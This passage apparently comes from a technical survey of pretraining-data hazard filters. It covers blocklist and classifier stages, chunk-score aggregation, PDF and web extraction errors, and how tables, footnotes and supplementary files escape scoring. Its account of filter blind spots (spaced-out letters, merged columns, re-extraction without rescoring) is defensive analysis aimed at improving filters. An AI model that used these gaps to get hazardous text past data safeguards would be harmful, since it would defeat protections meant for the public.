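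The blocklist has no context window, so it searches the whole text of every document, however long. A document goes to the second stage if it contains two or more blocklisted terms, although one sentence in the paper implies that the threshold is more than two. The blocklist sent 8.42% of documents in the main corpus to the second stage, and 9.36% of those in the annealing set, a smaller collection of higher-quality text used for the last part of training.

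The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. Two thirds of the hazardous documents were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because relevant knowledge on the web does not always look like a journal paper. The classifier scores every chunk of an escalated document, and the filter drops the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

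O'Brien and colleagues chose that threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Running both stages on all the data took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs and used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

For most of the text used to train O'Brien and colleagues' main filtered models, the number of blocklist terms alone decided whether a document was kept. Their "strong filter" dropped every document that the blocklist escalated. Their "weak filter" did the same in the main corpus but used both filtering stages on the annealing set, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

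| Test documents | Blocklist recall | Blocklist precision |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark papers and rewrites | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web documents with labels from Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The second row is weak evidence of recall on the web, because the web documents were drawn from those the blocklist had already escalated, which excluded any hazardous page without the listed terms. The published totals imply that the blocklist flagged all of them, 1,027 hazardous and 6,637 harmless, so adding them could only raise recall and lower precision. The 98.0% is better evidence, but it was measured on papers from the same collection that supplied the terms.

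O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the real corpus, and they think false positives are probably common. The documents that both stages removed included a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The threshold is 0.0105, so even a low hazard score in one chunk is enough to remove a document.

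The maximum rule rarely affects the main corpus because most documents there fit in one chunk, and every rule that averages or compares scores gives the same result for a single chunk. The choice of rule matters for long scientific papers and reports.

### Counting terms or measuring their density

A fixed limit on blocklist terms catches long documents more often than short ones, whatever their topic. Suppose the terms appear at random in harmless text, on average once every 10,000 tokens. A document of 1,220 tokens, the average in the main corpus, then has a 0.7% chance of containing two or more, while a document as long as the sample report has a 91% chance. The terms actually cluster in biology texts, so a long novel is less likely to be caught than this estimate implies, and a long medical textbook is almost certain to exceed the limit.

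This bias does little harm in a first stage, where it only sends more long documents to the classifier. It matters more in the strong filter, which drops them. A developer could reduce it by requiring both terms to appear in the same 512-token chunk. Under the same assumption, this would lower the chance of flagging a harmless 40,000-token document from 91% to about 10%, and the filter would still flag a hazardous passage dense in listed terms.

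One method that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried instead was to list names of things associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and score each document by how densely those names occurred. Density removes the bias against long harmless documents, but it dilutes hazardous passages in long documents. If the sample report's passage contains 12 listed names, its density is 20 per 1,000 tokens when it stands alone, but the density of the whole report is only 0.3. A 500-token news story that mentions one name in passing has a density of 2, nearly seven times that of the report.

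Chen and colleagues found that adding this score to their main classifier gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. Dilution in long documents could also have contributed. Using the highest density found in any chunk would avoid dilution but cause more false alarms, since a single mention raises the density more in a short chunk.

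Count and density are easy to confuse. *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens, replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders if a document has five or fewer, and drops the document if it has more. The paper describes the dropped documents as having a higher density of personal data, but the rule uses a count. It would drop a 300-page conference volume with six email addresses and keep a short page with five, even though the short page has the higher density.

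### How quality and toxicity filters do it

Quality filters often average passage scores, which makes sense because quality is usually a property of the whole text. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) rated text for writing style, facts, educational value and the expertise it requires. They had trained their model on excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so they split longer text into segments of that size and took the length-weighted mean of the ratings. Their corpus consisted of 1,024-token sequences, so the mean usually covered only about two segments, and one poor segment could still lower it substantially. They also set no fixed threshold. A higher rating made a text more likely to be selected, but a low rating did not rule it out.

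In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined chunk scores differently for two questions about the same Chinese web pages. They averaged all of a page's chunk scores to decide whether it was time-sensitive. To judge quality, they averaged only the top 20% of chunks, rounding up, to focus on the most informative parts. The result is the highest chunk score for a page of up to five chunks, and the mean of the two or more highest scores for a longer page.

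That rule would work badly for hazards in long documents. It gives the sample report a score of 0.078, and Gan and colleagues' exact method would give a lower one because it averages raw scores before converting them to values between 0 and 1. Their method also uses only the first 14 chunks, which overlap by half and cover about 3,840 tokens. This limits how many chunks can dilute a good passage, but it would exclude the hazardous passage.

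*Dolma* scores sentences for toxicity and removes only those above the threshold, so it needs no aggregation rule. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. If 5.5% of sentences were above the threshold, independently of one another, a 50-sentence page would have a 94% chance of containing at least one, so a rule that dropped the whole page for one such sentence would leave very few pages of that length.

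### Which rule suits which aim

For hazards that fit on a single page, taking the maximum chunk score is the best starting point. It is the only rule in the first table that gives the sample report the same score as its worst chunk, however much harmless text surrounds it. In guardrail experiments by Chen, Wu and Hu, flagging an input if any small chunk was unsafe nearly doubled F1 on the longest inputs.

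*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) compared ways to combine the vectors of a document's chunks for search. Taking the highest value at each position in the vectors scored a perfect 100 at finding passkeys planted in long texts. On three more realistic tasks it scored 26.7, 25.4 and 43.5, while the mean scored 65.0, 50.5 and 86.0. These lower scores are weak evidence against judging a document by its highest passage score, because finding a planted passkey is closer to the hazard problem. A maximum over vectors can also mix values from many chunks into a vector that matches none of them, whereas the maximum over scores is always the score of a real chunk.

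*A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era* (2025) makes the more relevant criticism that early retrieval systems, which ranked documents by the maximum or the sum of their passage scores, could overemphasize a single passage and lose evidence spread over several. Later systems tried to avoid this. A hazard filter should emphasize a single passage, but spread-out evidence can also matter. Ten chunks at 0.4 may be good grounds for suspicion, yet a threshold of 0.5 on the maximum would not flag them. The sum would reflect all ten, but it grows so quickly with length that a harmless document of 126 chunks at 0.02 outscores the sample report. The mean of the five highest scores, with its own lower threshold, is a better second test to run alongside the maximum.

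The mean passage score or the density of high-scoring passages works well for removing everything *about* a subject, such as the specialist literature on one group of viruses. These documents score high throughout, and a textbook that mentions the subject once stays in the corpus. But like truncation, these rules tend to miss a single hazardous page in a document on a broader subject.

The main drawback of using the maximum chunk score is false alarms in long documents. Checking alarms with a larger model can reduce them with less loss of recall than raising the threshold. The maximum identifies which chunk caused the alarm, so the larger model needs to reread only that chunk. If it rejects 90% of false alarms and confirms 97% of real ones, and errors are independent, the filter drops 3.9% of benign 79-chunk documents instead of 32.7%, and its recall for a single hazardous chunk is 92%. Raising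 the threshold to get the same 3.9% would lower recall to 82%. However, the second model has to be accurate on real documents, and Chen and colleagues' filter got worse when they added a prompted model as a second stage.

A false alarm also removes more text when the document is long. In the PDFs that Foppiano studied, documents of more than 50 pages held 53.5% of the text. Suppose these documents were all benign and each had 79 chunks. If a filter had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, and dropped any document with a flagged chunk, it would remove about a third of them, or 17% of all the text in the collection. Removing only the flagged chunks would take out 0.5% of the text.

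## Text extraction from PDFs and web pages

Scoring every chunk and taking the highest score catches a hazardous page only if the page's words reach the classifier. The classifier receives only the text that extraction software recovers from the original file, and that software sometimes skips pages, merges columns or adds sentences that aren't in the file.

### Why a PDF has no reading order

The PDF format is designed to make a page look the same on every screen and printer. Each page is stored as a list of instructions to select a font, move to a position and draw shapes. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) explain in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that a born-digital PDF (one exported from a word processor, for example) records characters and their positions, but not which of them form a heading or a paragraph. Even the spaces may be missing, because a program can leave a gap by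 drawing the next letter further to the right. In a scanned PDF, each page is a picture, with no characters unless someone has added a layer of recognized text.

An extractor therefore has to guess which letters form words and lines. It can find words by comparing the gaps between letters with the font size, and lines by grouping letters at the same height. If it then reads straight across a two-column page, it joins unrelated text. For example, if the left column is "The bakery opens / at seven" and the right column is "Dogs must stay / on a lead", the extractor produces "The bakery opens Dogs must stay at seven on a lead".

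Extraction can corrupt individual characters too. A font may number its letter shapes in any order and use a lookup table to link each shape to a letter. If the table is missing, the page looks normal on screen, but the extracted text is a string of unrelated symbols. An extractor can also lose the raised position of an exponent, which turns 10⁶ into 106.

Some PDFs have tags that mark headings and paragraphs, much as HTML does. The PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) criticizes Hugging Face's account of PDF extraction for ignoring these tags, along with metadata, embedded files and annotations. Embedded files and annotations can contain text that never appears on the page, such as a spreadsheet attached to a report.

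### Three kinds of extractor

Direct parsers, such as PyMuPDF, read characters and their positions from the file and infer the structure from simple rules, such as treating large text as a heading. They run on ordinary processors. They extract no text from scanned pages that lack a text layer, and they perform poorly on complex layouts, tables and mathematics.

Layout pipelines, such as Docling, use a small model to find the blocks on a page, match the file's characters to those blocks, and pass tables and figures to specialized tools. This usually keeps columns apart, but blocks can end up in the wrong order and words can break up, as in "A t t h e S how", an example from one of Hugging Face's prompts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* that a missed block or a wrong label can affect every later step, and that correcting such errors across components is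 difficult.

Vision-language models transcribe text from an image of the page, which is a form of optical character recognition (OCR). They can read scans, and Hugging Face rates them best for reading order and for structures such as tables. But because they generate text, they can produce names, tables or whole pages that are not in the original. They can also get stuck repeating themselves. The model Hugging Face used sometimes did this until it ran out of context, and catching the loops early raised its speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second.

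The table applies speeds measured by Hugging Face, and by Rangapur and colleagues for OCRia-1, to an 80-page document like the sample report.

| Extractor | Kind | Time for 80 pages | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypdfium2 | Direct parser | 0.3 seconds | CPU |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Direct parser | 15 seconds | CPU |
| Docling, as optimized by Hugging Face | Layout pipeline | 111 seconds | CPU |
| RolmOCR | Vision-language model | 15 seconds | H100 GPU |
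| OCRia-1 | Vision-language model | 8 seconds | B200 GPU |

The GPU figures apply only when the model processes many pages at once. A GPU also costs far more per hour than a CPU, so developers of large corpora have a strong reason to parse directly whenever they can.

### What Hugging Face found in 1.3 billion PDFs

Hugging Face is unusually open about what went wrong during extraction in its post on FinePDFs. The post is dated January 6, 2025, but it describes tests from May 2025 and cites the Olmo 3 technical report, which came out that December. The PDF Association lists the post under January 6, 2026, so the printed year is almost certainly a typo. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reported the corpus's release in September 2025, with 475 million documents and roughly 3 trillion tokens.

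Many crawled PDFs were incomplete before extraction began. In one Common Crawl collection from 2023, 25.6% of PDFs were truncated, compared with about 2% of HTML files, because images and embedded fonts push PDFs over the size limit. In *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Nagel and Vaughan, 2025), Common Crawl reported that raising the limit from 1 to 5 MiB had reduced the truncated share of PDFs from 25.7% to 6.8%, and of HTML files from 2.2% to 0.04%. Files in older crawls remained truncated, so Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of them again. It got usable PDFs for 45%, and many of the other links were dead.

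Hugging Face trained a small classifier to send scanned PDFs to RolmOCR and all others to Docling, because running a vision-language model on every PDF would have cost too much. In its labeled sample, 10% of complete PDFs and 36% of truncated ones needed OCR, probably because scans make large files. A size limit therefore removes scanned documents more often than others.

The classifier had an F1 of 0.71, but this figure is imprecise because the test set had only about 320 PDFs, of which perhaps 45 needed OCR. Hugging Face chose a threshold that favoured recall, and 29% of the 1.29 billion PDFs went to OCR, about twice the share in the labelled data. Sending too many files to OCR is the safer mistake, since a scan sent to Docling loses its text, while a born-digital file sent to RolmOCR only wastes computing time.

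A mostly digital document with a few scanned pages is harder to route. The classifier used features from eight random pages and from the document as a whole. If the hazardous page in the sample report were the only scanned one, eight random pages would include it 10% of the time, and even then the seven digital pages would outweigh it. The report would go to Docling, and the scanned page would probably be missing from the extracted text.

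On about 0.1% of pages, all of them blank or mostly pictures, RolmOCR wrote fluent paragraphs unrelated to anything on the page. In one example, it turned a page of decorative handwriting into a short essay on networks and the interconnectedness of modern society. The invented text always started in the same way, so Hugging Face searched for that opening, had a second model check whether the page was blank or pictorial, and deleted the text if so. This search would not have caught a wrong number or an invented name on an otherwise accurate page, so the 0.1% figure doesn't include such errors.

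Hugging Face also trained a classifier to grade extraction quality from 0 for text with any garbage in it to 3 for clean text. A cutoff of 2.5 would have removed 64.2% of the documents, which suggests that small faults such as stray spaces are very common. The true share of faulty documents may be lower, because a model that predicts grades on a scale tends to avoid the extremes and may have graded some clean documents just under 2.5. Language models trained on the cleaner text were hardly better than models trained on all of it. Minor damage apparently does little to stop a model from learning, so developers can't rely on it to make hazardous text harmless.

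### How accurate current extractors are

Scores on the most widely used test, OmniDocBench, suggest that extraction is nearly solved. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages, and its overall score averages the results for text, formulas and tables (*OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, 2026). In October 2026, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reported 96.96 out of 100, and *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reported 96.74 for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters.

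The olmOCR-Bench benchmark consists of 7,010 small tests on 1,403 pages, such as whether a given sentence is present or whether two passages come out in the right order. Rangapur and colleagues list nine systems, with overall scores from 75.2 to 87.6. Scores on old scans ranged from 41.8 to 58.2. The overall scores also depend on how the testers prepare the pages. When Rangapur and colleagues ran six of the other systems themselves at the benchmark's standard image size, the scores were 1.8 to 5.7 points below the published ones.

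*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, a harder test. It uses 1,475 newly generated pages, partly to avoid any that models had seen in training. Each page also comes in two other versions, one with simulated damage and one that had been through a real camera, photocopier or messaging app.

| Model | OmniDocBench v1.6 | New pages, clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
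|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.87 | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 |

TeleOCR's OmniDocBench score comes from *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). Both models scored at least nine points lower on clean pages that were new to them. The new pages may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the older test. Across all 58 models, scores fell another 11.61 points on average with real capture. The best model averaged 79.69 over the three versions. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* has since claimed the top score on PureDocBench among the models it compared.

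Layout pipelines tend to lose the most points when images are poor. In PureDocBench, they lost 14.2 points on real captures, compared with 9.3 for general-purpose vision-language models. Li, Ma and colleagues cite an extreme case in which the pipeline PP-StructureV3 fell from 84.68 on scans to 37.98 on skewed pages. Photographs of paper are probably rarer in a web crawl than born-digital files, so the clean-page scores are the better guide for most documents.

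The overall scores in OmniDocBench and PureDocBench don't include reading order, which matters for building a filter. GLM-5.3-Flash had the best average on PureDocBench but scored 60.4 for reading order, while TeleOCR scored 75.1. A model can also omit a detail without leaving any sign of it. One system in PureDocBench left out a label and its 25% weight from a chart of company ratings but copied the labels on either side correctly.

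### Web pages

Most developers use a single extractor for all web pages because models trained on text from different extractors get similar scores on standard tests. However, *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of extractor had a large effect on which pages ended up in the corpus. The researchers ran three popular extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) on the same web pages, then put each version through the same quality filter and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

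The classifier didn't necessarily classify 61% of pages differently, because deduplication may have kept a different copy of the same article in each version. The filter also kept the top 11% of each version rather than every page above a fixed score, so a page could drop out because other pages' scores had risen. And a quality classifier is probably more sensitive to leftover menus and odd formatting than a hazard classifier would be. Some of the difference was systematic, though. On 7.6% of websites with at least 50 surviving pages, at least 80% of those pages came from one extractor.

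The extractors differ most on tables and code. jusText looks for ordinary sentences, so it generally removes tables and often removes code. trafilatura keeps tables but can lose the contents of cells. resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes merges columns. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which pages with tables made up one-fifth, then tested them on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. On HumanEval, a programming test, jusText was again last, and the largest gap was 3.6 points.

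If a developer runs the filter on text extracted with jusText but trains on text extracted with resiliparse, the model would be trained on tables that the filter never scored. The WikiTQ results show that models learn from such tables.

Li and colleagues recommend combining the pages that survive under any of the three extractors, which gave them up to 71% more text, or 58% after another round of deduplication. The same rule would be risky for a hazard filter. If the filter misses 10% of hazardous pages in each version and the misses are independent, 27% of hazardous pages survive in at least one version. Dropping a page from all versions whenever the filter flags any of them would reduce that to 0.1%. Real misses overlap a lot, so both figures would be closer to 10%. Dropping pages this way also produces more false alarms, up to three times as many as with one extractor.

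### How extraction errors change a hazard score

The effect of extraction errors is easiest to calculate for keyword filters. The blocklist filter in *Deep Ignorance* escalates a document that contains two or more listed terms, and it counts only exact matches. If each character has an independent chance c of being extracted wrongly, a 12-letter term still matches with probability (1 − c)¹².

| Characters wrong | A 12-letter term survives | At least two survive out of 2 mentions | At least two survive out of 12 mentions |
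|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 89% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | 20% |

A passage that repeats its technical terms can lose many of them to extraction errors and still trigger the filter, but one that uses each term only once is much more likely to be missed. The calculation overstates how reliably the filter catches long passages, however, because extraction errors come in clusters. If a font's lookup table is missing, every term in that font is lost.

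A keyword filter will miss a term with a stray space in the middle, although a capable language model can often still work out the word. Filter builders can clean the scored text before the search, for example by rejoining split words and removing hyphens at line ends.

Transformer classifiers don't need exact matches, but they depend on familiar tokens. If spaces separate all the letters of a word, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, produces one token per letter. The sample report's hazardous passage of about 450 words would grow from 600 tokens to more than 2,000. It would no longer reliably fit in a 2,048-token chunk, and a filter that truncates documents would process less of any document with this spacing.

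Misread words can also lower the score directly. In the simple averaging classifier used earlier to illustrate dilution, the passage gives a 2,048-token chunk a score of 0.16. If half of the hazardous tokens become unrecognizable and count as benign, the score falls to 0.06. When Kumar, Makhija and Gupta added simulated typing errors to film reviews in 2020, BERT became significantly worse at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, partly because its tokenizer split the misspelled words into fragments with little meaning. OCR makes different mistakes, such as confusing letters with similar shapes, but the tokenizer would break up misread words in much the same way.

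Scrambled text order leaves most single words intact, so it does little harm to a keyword search for single terms, but it can split a multi-word term across two lines. It does more harm to a classifier that relies on context. If an extractor merges a column of hazardous text with a column about something else, lines from each column interrupt sentences in the other. The hazardous text also spreads over twice as many tokens, which halves its concentration even before the filter splits the document into chunks.

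Some errors affect which classifier is run on a document. Hugging Face's language identifier had trouble with pages full of symbols, and when a document failed the test for its most likely language, the pipeline tried the next one. Documents that fit no language were labeled "unknown". If a developer runs an English hazard classifier only on the English part of such a corpus, it will miss English documents labeled as another language or as "unknown". A language model that also trains on those other parts will then train on English documents that the classifier never checked.

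All of these effects can also raise scores, which leads the filter to remove some safe text. Merged columns may put two harmless words side by side that look alarming together, and an invented paragraph may contain alarming text that was not in the source.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One extraction error may have spread to both the scientific literature and language models. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but it appears in about two dozen papers. In February 2025, Retraction Watch reported a likely source, a 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews* in which "vegetative" appears in the left column, level with "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across both columns would have joined the words.

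The phrase may instead be a mistranslation from Persian, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Early examples of the phrase in English come from papers by Iranian authors, and for those papers a mistranslation is more plausible than a phrase borrowed from a bad scan of a 1959 article.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, in *The Conversation* in April 2025, concluded that both errors had happened independently. When they gave language models snippets from the old articles to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the false phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They thought Common Crawl was the most likely source but could not inspect the training data. The test doesn't show where the models learned the phrase, since GPT-3's training data could have included the badly scanned article, the mistranslated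 papers or both.

If the scan did contribute, the models learned a phrase that was in the extracted text but not on the original page, so checking the PDF by eye would not have revealed it. Reading the original document may likewise not show why a hazard filter missed it, so a developer investigating a miss has to look at the extracted text as well.

### When the filter and the model get different text

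The table sorts common extraction problems by whether they create a blind spot.

| What happens | Text the filter scores | Text the model learns from | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parser skips a scanned page | Page missing | Page missing | No |
| A missing lookup table turns a page into symbols | Unreadable | Unreadable | No |
| An extractor puts spaces inside words | Damaged | Damaged | Yes, if the model can still learn from it |
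| The developer scores one extractor's output and trains on another's | No tables | Tables included | Yes |
| The developer extracts the corpus again but keeps the old scores | Old version | New version | Yes, wherever the new version recovers more |

The last case is becoming more likely as extractors improve. Hugging Face chose its OCR model in May 2025, and many better ones have come out since. A developer who wants more text from the same PDFs can now run a current model on every page. In the version of the sample report with one scanned page, this would add the hazardous text to the corpus for the first time, while the document kept the low scores that were correct for the old extraction. The same would happen with a new extractor that reads attachments and annotations that earlier ones ignored.

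Developers already re-extract pages that someone else has selected. Li, Gardner and colleagues describe how the developers of Nemotron-CC-Math, a corpus of mathematical web pages, took page addresses from existing datasets and extracted the pages again with a text-based browser and a language model. This is a sensible way to recover equations that the first extractors had lost. But if a developer did the same with a hazard-filtered corpus and didn't run the filter again, tables and formulas missing from the first version would go into training unscored.

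A list of approved web addresses may come from a crawl that truncated files at 1 MiB, so the filter checked at most the first part of a long PDF. If a later crawl retrieves the whole file from the same address, the old list can admit text that the filter never checked.

To prevent this, a pipeline can store each score with a fingerprint of the exact text that produced it, a short code that changes whenever the text does. Before training, the pipeline compares each stored fingerprint with that of the current text and rescores any document that no longer matches. Rescoring takes very little computation compared with training.

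## Tables, footnotes, code and supplementary files

A hazard classifier can misjudge a text because of its format, even when extraction recovers every character. Classifiers learn mostly from prose, where sentences tend to name their subject and describe what happened to it. A table cell, footnote or line of code often does neither, so the same information can get a lower score in these formats than in prose.

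### What a table loses when it becomes text

Suppose a filter looks for advice on watering houseplants, as a harmless stand-in for a hazard. A gardening guide has this table, with the caption "Weekly water for houseplants, in millilitres":

| Plant | Pot width (cm) | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 12 | 300 | 150 |
| Cactus | 10 | 60 | 10ᵃ |

A note under the table explains the letter: "Only if the soil is completely dry." Many pipelines flatten tables by writing out the cells row by row. If the caption, headers and note end up somewhere else, the classifier gets this:

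> Fern 12 300 150 Cactus 10 60 10a

That could be part of a price list. Nothing in it refers to water, and the footnote letter has merged with a number. A classifier trained on articles about plant care would be unlikely to give it a high score.

If the language model trains on the same line, it learns almost nothing about watering, so the miss does no harm. The miss matters when the training text keeps headers that the scored text has lost. Chunking can cause this mismatch even if no text is deleted, because a long table's headers usually appear only once. If a table is 8,000 tokens long and the classifier reads chunks of 512, only the first of 16 chunks has the headers. A language model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens could read the headers and all the rows together.

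A pipeline can repeat a table's header row at the start of each chunk, which takes up about 4% of a 512-token chunk if the header is 20 tokens long. The pipeline can also write the header beside each value ("Plant: fern; pot width: 12 cm; summer water: 300 ml"), which is closer to prose but uses several times as many tokens.

The text format of a table affects even large models. *T2R-bench* (2025) had three models write reports from industrial tables in Markdown, HTML and JSON. All three did best with Markdown, scoring 3.3 to 4.7 points higher than with their worst format. However, *TABVERSE* (2026) tested models on counting rows and looking up cells, and found that HTML was often the safest choice and that Markdown was less stable for some models, so a developer would have to try several formats with their own classifier. The effect on hazard scores may be smaller, since recognizing a table's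 subject is easier than writing a report from it.

### Footnotes and captions

Notes to a technical table often give the units, conditions or exceptions that make its numbers usable. If a chunk boundary separates the notes from the table, neither part may look hazardous alone, even if the two are hazardous together.

Footnote marks can also break up technical terms. In *Literature mining of genetic variants for curation*, Jimeno Yepes and Verspoor (2014) ran mutation-recognition software on papers about inherited and other cancers. The software missed one mutation because its printed name contained footnote letters. When the superscripts are converted to plain text, "1704_1705delAG" becomes "1704_1705deleAGb". A blocklist that needs exact matches would miss it too.

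Captions and headings can name a subject that the content itself leaves out. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a system that collects drug research data from papers. The system keeps headings, captions and table footnotes because they often describe experimental conditions, and a hazard filter could keep them for the same reason.

Ordinary cleaning can remove this context. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face deleted lines that recurred at the top or bottom of many pages, even if their digits differed, to remove running headers and company names. A rule like this could also delete the header row that a long table repeats on every page, and with it the only words that explain the columns.

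### Code and notation

A knitter can easily follow "k2, p2 to last 3 sts, k2tog, k1", but a classifier trained on essays about knitting might not recognize it as knitting, because it contains none of the words those essays use. A language model trained on thousands of knitting patterns may well interpret it correctly. Source code raises the same problem when its variables have one-letter names and it has no comments.

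Unfamiliar formats can also cause false alarms, as source code did in the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audit.

Developers of quality filters have trained separate classifiers for code. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained 15, one for each programming language, to predict a large model's ratings of educational value from 0 to 5. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that the ratings covered 500,000 pieces of code and that the F1 for recognizing code rated 3 or higher was above 0.7 for most languages. *Olmo 3* reused these classifiers and selected the best code within each language rather than across all languages. An F1 of 0.7 is modest for specialized classifiers, but educational value is a vague target, and a hazard might be easier to recognize.

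Hugging Face says that a simple rule about curly brackets removed many pages with code from its earlier FineWeb corpus. This removed useful training data but did not cause hazardous content to be missed.

### What hazard classifiers learn from

The experts who built the benchmark behind *Deep Ignorance* labeled almost only scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on these papers might perform poorly on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, so they added papers rewritten by one Llama model and web pages labeled by another.

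| Training documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with the benchmark's own labels | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labeled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

The rewrites add variety, but lectures, exams and articles all consist mainly of sentences. No category is for tables, spreadsheets or supplementary files, although some of the web pages probably contain tables.

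The classifier could also learn to treat Llama's writing style as a sign of hazard, because 71% of the rewrites in the training data are hazardous, compared with 11% of the web pages. The test set would only partly expose this, because it is similarly uneven, with 58% of its rewrites and 13% of its web pages hazardous. A developer can avoid the problem by making the hazardous share the same in every format.

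*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured how much style alone affects safety classifiers. The researchers used a language model to restyle 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and narratives. People who labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four classifiers on both versions. One classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% in one style, while restyling responses as lists changed every classifier's miss rate by two points at most. Two points is one of the 50 harmful responses, so only the larger changes mean much. The result for lists is encouraging, but these lists still had complete phrases, unlike a flattened table.

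Training text from a different extractor may have a similar effect. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared three quality classifiers for Arabic web text that were trained on different combinations of datasets, and found that their accuracy varied with the format of the test documents. The classifiers' training data differed in more than format, so this is weaker evidence than the restyling experiment.

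### Tables and symbols removed during cleaning

Many tables in FinePDFs had misaligned columns or missing headers. Hugging Face trained small models on four versions of the data, with the tables left alone, cleaned up, removed if faulty, or all removed. The version without any tables scored best. Hugging Face suspected this was partly because only two of the test tasks required understanding tables. It chose the second-best option and cleaned only the faulty tables.

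That decision was sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that models learn nothing from tables, because a test set with few questions about tables can't detect most of what a model learns from them. Repairing tables after the classifier has scored them can also cause the filter to miss hazardous content, because the language model then trains on tables that are easier to understand than the ones the classifier scored.

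The copy that Hugging Face used for language identification lacked tables and symbol-heavy pages, so a hazard classifier that reused it would miss pages of formulas and code as well as tables. A supplementary file that contains only tables would have no text left in such a copy, so it could be labeled "unknown" or as the wrong language and never reach an English hazard classifier.

Strict quality filters reduce the problem because they also remove many tables from the training data. One of Hugging Face's prompts gave "basic data tables without explanation" a score of 1 out of 5. A cutoff of 3.5 on that scale would have excluded them along with most other text. For the main FinePDFs corpus, Hugging Face removed only documents that scored below 1, to get rid of spam, so plain data tables could stay.

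### How much detail is only in supplements

Journals let scientists publish long tables, extra methods and raw data as separate files. Estimates of how many papers have them differ widely. *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency* (Wei, Leaman and colleagues, 2025) found supplements for 40% of articles from 2023 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files* (Gobeill, Caucheteur and colleagues, 2025) put the share at around 80% for open-access articles from the 2020s. The share also varies by field. In *Systematic review of marine environmental DNA metabarcoding studies*, 93.3% of the sampled papers had at least one supplementary file.

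Jimeno Yepes and Verspoor measured how much a person would miss by reading only the main article. The databases COSMIC and InSiGHT list genetic variants that human curators found in particular papers. The researchers ran their software on those papers and counted how many of the listed variants it recovered from each part.

| Text searched | COSMIC: 33,814 variants in 563 articles | InSiGHT: 252 variants in 13 articles |
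|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full text without tables | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Tables in the article | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Supplementary files | about 50% | 34.9% |
| Everything combined | 52.9% | 45.6% |

The software had an F1 of 0.92 on an ordinary benchmark, so it recognized variants in prose well. Most of the variants it missed in these papers were in supplements and tables, which a test on prose alone would not have revealed. One text file contained 7,878 of the missed variants, with the details of each spread over several columns.

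The percentages overstate how often an article puts its findings in a supplement, because a few papers with very long lists of variants dominate them. In the larger set of COSMIC papers for which the software found variants in the full text, it recovered 42% of variants from papers with ten or fewer, but only 0.4% from papers with more than 30. The InSiGHT figure for supplements comes from a single article.

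Newer studies support the main result. In *Assessing the use of supplementary materials to improve genomic variant discovery*, Pasche, Mottaz and colleagues (2023) searched for 1,803 variants and did not find 907 of them in any abstract or full text. They found at least one match in supplements for 571 of those 907 (63%). The researchers checked 41 of the supplementary documents by hand, and about two thirds were correct matches. More than half of the information in them was computer predictions of whether a variant causes disease, so it was less valuable than the match rate suggests.

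Gobeill and colleagues searched articles and their supplements for accession numbers, which identify single entries in biological databases, and found 97% of them only in the supplements. When they searched for database names, adding supplements increased the number of articles with a match by just 6%. Readers can therefore usually tell from the main article which databases the researchers used, but they need the supplement to find the individual entries. If hazards follow the same pattern, a filter could often recognize a dangerous subject from the article but would need the supplement to find the details.

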